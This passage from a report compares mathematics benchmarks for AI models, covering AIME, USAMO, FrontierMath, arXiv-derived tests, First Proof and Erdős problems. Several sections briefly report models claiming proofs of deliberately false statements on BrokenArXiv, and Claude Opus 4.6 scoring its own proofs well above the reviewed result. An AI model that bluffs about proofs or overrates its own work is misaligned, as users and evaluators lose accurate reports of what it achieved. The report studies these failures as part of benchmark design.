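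None of the three measures is reliable enough to settle the question for o4-mini. The step-checking model gave GPT-4.1-mini 93.0% and the much stronger GPT-5 57.5% without Python, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that such checkers perform poorly on long solutions. GPT-5 was the judge for the other two measures, but it also chose the problems and was one of the seven models tested. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of 40 problems themselves, and both agreed with GPT-5 on 76.2% of the cases it had classed as "helpful but not sufficient". o4-mini also had more correct answers to assess when it used Python, presumably on harder problems, and this alone could raise the share of missing steps.

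A review of the ten most suspect solutions from each model found that 54.3% used code in place of an argument, with o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 doing so more often than the Gemini models. Because the review covered only the most suspect solutions, it shows that o4-mini sometimes did this, but not how often.

Problems 5 and 15 have finitely many cases, so a correct program that checks them all proves the answer, even though it skips every step of the solution by hand. Gemini's search, however, covered only part of an infinite range, and the decimal in Problem 14 only suggests an exact value.

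## Choosing a harder mathematics test

### How long the AIME lasted

On 11 December 2025, eight months after o4-mini's release, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 Thinking had answered every AIME 2025 problem correctly without tools. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives 94.0% for GPT-5.1, released four weeks earlier, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 95.0%. Python could not improve on GPT-5.2's perfect score, so the dispute over tools stopped mattering for this exam.

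GPT-5, released in August 2025, solved even Problem 15 of AIME I, the problem that best suited Python. No model in Epoch AI's data had solved it a month earlier. After the release, Epoch rated contest problems on a ten-point difficulty scale and checked how models did at each level. GPT-5 scored 69% on the last two problems of each AIME paper, and it solved all four at least once in MathArena's four attempts.

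The AIME 2025 problems had been public for ten months when OpenAI published GPT-5.2's 100%, so contamination is harder to rule out for that model than for o4-mini. But models also did very well on the next exam. *Beyond Benchmarks* (May 2026), an account of MathArena's newer tests, gives GPT-5.5 97% on AIME 2026, or about one miss in 30 problems. It concludes that the AIME no longer distinguishes leading models and is mainly useful for testing smaller ones and for measuring the effect of new methods. In 2026, Mavrin used AIME 2025 to check a harness for an open model, and Cheng and colleagues used it to test a training method. The exam is easy to mark, and a small model that scores 60% on it still has plenty of room to improve.

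### What a replacement needs

A replacement test should be hard enough to leave room above current scores, but not so hard that every model scores zero, which would also make the models impossible to distinguish. Models shouldn't be able to use brute-force search in Python to avoid the reasoning the setters intended. The problems should be new to the models, and different markers should give the same answer the same score. The test also needs enough problems to measure performance precisely. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error due to the choice of problems is about 9 percentage points with 30 problems and about 3 with 300.

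These requirements conflict. Proofs are harder to replace with a search, but someone has to read them, which keeps proof tests short. Secret problems stay out of training data, but outsiders can't check the answers.

### Harder contests with final answers

The easiest replacement to adopt in spring 2025 was HMMT, because *MathArena* tested models on its February 2025 problems as well as on the AIME. Without tools, o4-mini at high effort scored 82.5% on HMMT and 91.7% on the AIME, so it missed about twice as many problems on HMMT. The extra difficulty also made differences easier to see. Lowering o4-mini from high to medium effort reduced its score by 7.5 points on the AIME and 15.8 on HMMT.

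HMMT still had the AIME's other weaknesses. It had only 30 problems, it gave no extra credit for full solutions, and Epoch's objection to Python applied to it too. It left more room for scores to rise, but only until December 2025, when OpenAI reported 99.4% for GPT-5.2 without tools.

MathArena tried to leave more room for scores to improve by choosing problems that models had already failed. In August 2025 it collected hard problems from that year's contests and ran the leading models on them. The 12 problems that none of the models solved became a test called Apex, and 48 that at least one model failed became the Apex Shortlist. By May 2026, the best scores were 80% on Apex and 94% on the Shortlist.

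Selecting problems this way guarantees low scores at the start, but part of the later rise may not reflect real improvement. A model that solves a problem a third of the time can easily fail it during selection and then appear to improve when rerun. Apex also has so few problems that each is worth more than 8 points.

### Proof contests

The AIME helps select students for the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a proof contest with six problems worth 7 points each. Guessing a pattern or matching a decimal to an exact value can earn full credit on the AIME, but not in a proof. MathArena's graders wrote a marking scheme for the 2025 USAMO problems, and two judges independently marked each anonymised solution. o4-mini averaged 8.1 points out of 42, or 19%, and no model reached 25%. These results were the strongest evidence at the time that high AIME scores overstated models' mathematical ability.

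That weakness did not last long either. In July 2025 several experimental models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad without using tools. They solved all but the last of the six problems, which Epoch rated 9 on a scale on which the hardest AIME problems rate 6. Users could not yet get the same performance. Epoch gave the public version of one of these models, Google's Deep Think, ten attempts at each of two problems from the 2024 Olympiad, and it failed every time. But GPT-5.5 later scored 98.2% on USAMO 2026.

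Marking is still difficult. For USAMO 2026, MathArena had three AI models mark the proofs, and people then reviewed every solution. Claude Opus 4.6's final score was 47.0%. GPT-5.4 had also given it 47.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had given itself 58.9%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had given it 66.1%. Relying on Gemini alone would have inflated the score by about 19 points, more than enough to reorder a ranking. Even with perfect marking, six problems are too few to compare models reliably, and *Beyond Benchmarks* recommends using such contests only to follow the progress of the field as a whole.

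### FrontierMath and private problems

Epoch AI's FrontierMath comes closest to providing many unseen problems that can be marked automatically. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) describes several hundred unpublished problems that take expert mathematicians hours or days. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to early graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. In July 2025 o4-mini had the best Tier 4 score of any model, solving three of 48 problems (6.3%), while most other models solved none.

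Epoch objected to Python on the AIME, but it lets models run code and search the web on FrontierMath, whose problems are supposed to be hard even for experts with computers and access to research papers. Using Python is therefore normal on FrontierMath, and OpenAI reported GPT-5.2's FrontierMath score with Python in the same table as its AIME score without tools.

The main complaint about FrontierMath is unequal access. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems on which Epoch scores models, along with their solutions. Epoch holds back the other 20. MathArena argued that such selective access gives some developers an advantage, and that outsiders cannot verify results on a private test.

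OpenAI may not have trained on the problems it has, and the 20 held-back problems allow a partial check. If an OpenAI model did much better on the 28 problems OpenAI has than on the other 20, that would be suspicious. The check is weak because, for a model that solves about half of each group, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so a gap of 25 points could still be chance.

FrontierMath left far more room for improvement than the contests, but models made most of that improvement within a year. GPT-5.2 scored 40.3% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 14.6% on Tier 4 in December 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, written when GPT-5 was new, pooled more than 100 runs by various models and estimated that they would solve less than 70% of the problems even with unlimited retries. According to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone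 underestimated it* (2026), models had reached 94% by September 2026. This doesn't refute Epoch's estimate, which applied only to the models of its day, but it shows that such an estimate is a poor guide to how the next generation will perform.

The two scores in that comparison come from slightly different versions of the test. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch released a second version on 12 June 2026 with 338 problems, 12 of them public. The revision is unlikely to explain a rise this large, but small differences between scores from before and after it mean little. At 94%, errors in the answer key also begin to matter, and outsiders can't check the private problems for them.

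Models now solve most of the questions in new hard collections soon after they are written. For *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), 49 mathematicians wrote 100 research-level questions with known answers between April and May 2026. Five models with one attempt each left 41 unsolved. Twenty runs each by three of those models cut the number to 16, and three runs with two slower, more powerful models cut it to two. A question counts as solved here if any model solved it in any run. One model's score on a single attempt would therefore be much lower, but almost none of the questions are still out of reach.

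*Riemann-Bench* (2026) reported in April that every leading model scored below 10% on its research-level problems, even with code and web search, and concluded that the models could not yet do research-level mathematics. That conclusion was out of date by 20 May, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry.

### New problems for every test

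Instead of keeping one set of problems secret, a test can use each set once and then publish it. First Proof, a non-profit run by mathematicians, asks researchers for problems they have solved but not yet published, with proofs of at most 12 pages. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) gives each AI system one attempt at ten such problems, and about 30 experts mark the proofs without knowing which system wrote them. Wrong answers can lose marks, which discourages bluffing.

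First Proof (2026) reported that in October 2026 GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36, and ProofCouncil, a harness that calls several models, solved nine for $1,888. The system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none. Each problem was solved by at least one system. In June, the best model had solved six or seven of a different set of ten, according to *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

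First Proof uses unseen problems and marks answers carefully. It takes money from OpenAI and Anthropic, but it publishes the problems, proofs, referee reports and logs, so readers can check the results. It has too few problems for a lead of nine to seven to mean much. If ProofCouncil solved the same seven problems as GPT-6 Astra plus two more, the sign-flip test used earlier for Python gives a 50% probability that a gap at least that large, in either direction, would arise by chance. The change from June to October is also hard to interpret, because the October problems may have been easier. The next batch is due in January 2027.

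MathArena gets larger numbers by drawing problems from new papers on the preprint server arXiv. An AI model drafts questions from the abstracts, and a person checks them. ArXivMath asks for a final answer. BrokenArXiv alters a true result until it is false and asks the model to prove it. ArXivLean asks for a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. *Beyond Benchmarks* gives these scores for May 2026:

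| Test | Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 | 6 | 98.2% | 95.2% | 74.4% |
| ArXivMath | 103 | 74.1% | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| BrokenArXiv | 87 | 71.7% | 37.7% | 16.2% |
| ArXivLean | 41 | 17.1% | 17.1% | 14.6% |

ArXivMath is the closest successor to the AIME. It has more than three times as many problems and is as easy to mark. MathArena switches tools off for it because a model with web access could find the source paper. That also removes Python, so the test doesn't measure how well a model combines reasoning with code. The room for improvement is also shrinking. LLM Reference, a site that collects scores, lists Claude Opus 5 at about 91% on the 49 problems of the June 2026 edition, though these may have been easier than the earlier ones.

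BrokenArXiv separated the models best in May. It also tests whether a model recognises that a task is impossible, which the AIME can't do because every AIME question has an answer. Most models claimed to prove most of the false statements on BrokenArXiv. However, a model passes if it says it cannot find a proof, so one that refused every request would score 100%. A high score is therefore meaningful only alongside results from a test with true statements.

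ArXivLean had by far the most room for improvement, but the 17.1% score is seven problems out of 41, and Gemini solved only one fewer. The score is probably also out of date, given what models have since done in Lean.

### Problems that nobody has solved

The main attraction of testing models on unsolved problems is that the answers can't leak, because nobody has them. Lean can also do much of the marking. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem, but after that, neither the length of the proof nor the marker's opinion of its author matters. Brute force is less of a worry too, because a counterexample found by a program settles a conjecture however little insight the search took.

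Announcements of solved problems are a poor measure of a model's mathematical ability. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* builds on a list of faults that the mathematician Terence Tao gave in a 2026 lecture. Companies announce successes but not failures, so nobody knows the success rate. They often leave out the cost and how much mathematicians helped. Parts of a solution may already have been in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems under the same conditions.

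Their benchmark fixes most of this. Bloom chose 68 problems from 652 open ones that Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and no human help, and must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that GPT-6 Astra held the record that September on Epoch's composite index of mathematical ability. Its low score therefore reflects the difficulty of the test more than any weakness peculiar to the model.

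Of the candidates here, FrontierMath Erdős had the most room for higher scores in the second half of 2026. But with scores of two and zero it could barely rank the models, and fewer of its problems remain unsolved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 by late October. Later models can train on any published solutions, which brings back the contamination that unsolved problems were meant to prevent. The 17 solutions also show how much the score depends on the rules, since solvers outside the benchmark had no $300 limit.

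OpenAI's release of hundreds of results on 6 October 2026 came closer to a measurement than most announcements because it included the number of problems tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372, or about 6% of the problems tried. Much of the rest were special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42%. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Whether 6% is good depends on which problems OpenAI chose, and no other model has a score on them. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes an attempt to partly address this lack of context, in which mathematicians sort open problems into tiers by significance.

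The most famous example came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof-checking programs. No readable version exists yet. Alpöge's attempt to write one passed 250,000 pages, according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026).

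The proof settles whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it doesn't give Claude a score that can be compared with another model's. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, so the achievement belongs to both of them. The test also can't be repeated, because the proof is public and a later model that produces one may have learned it from Alpöge's.
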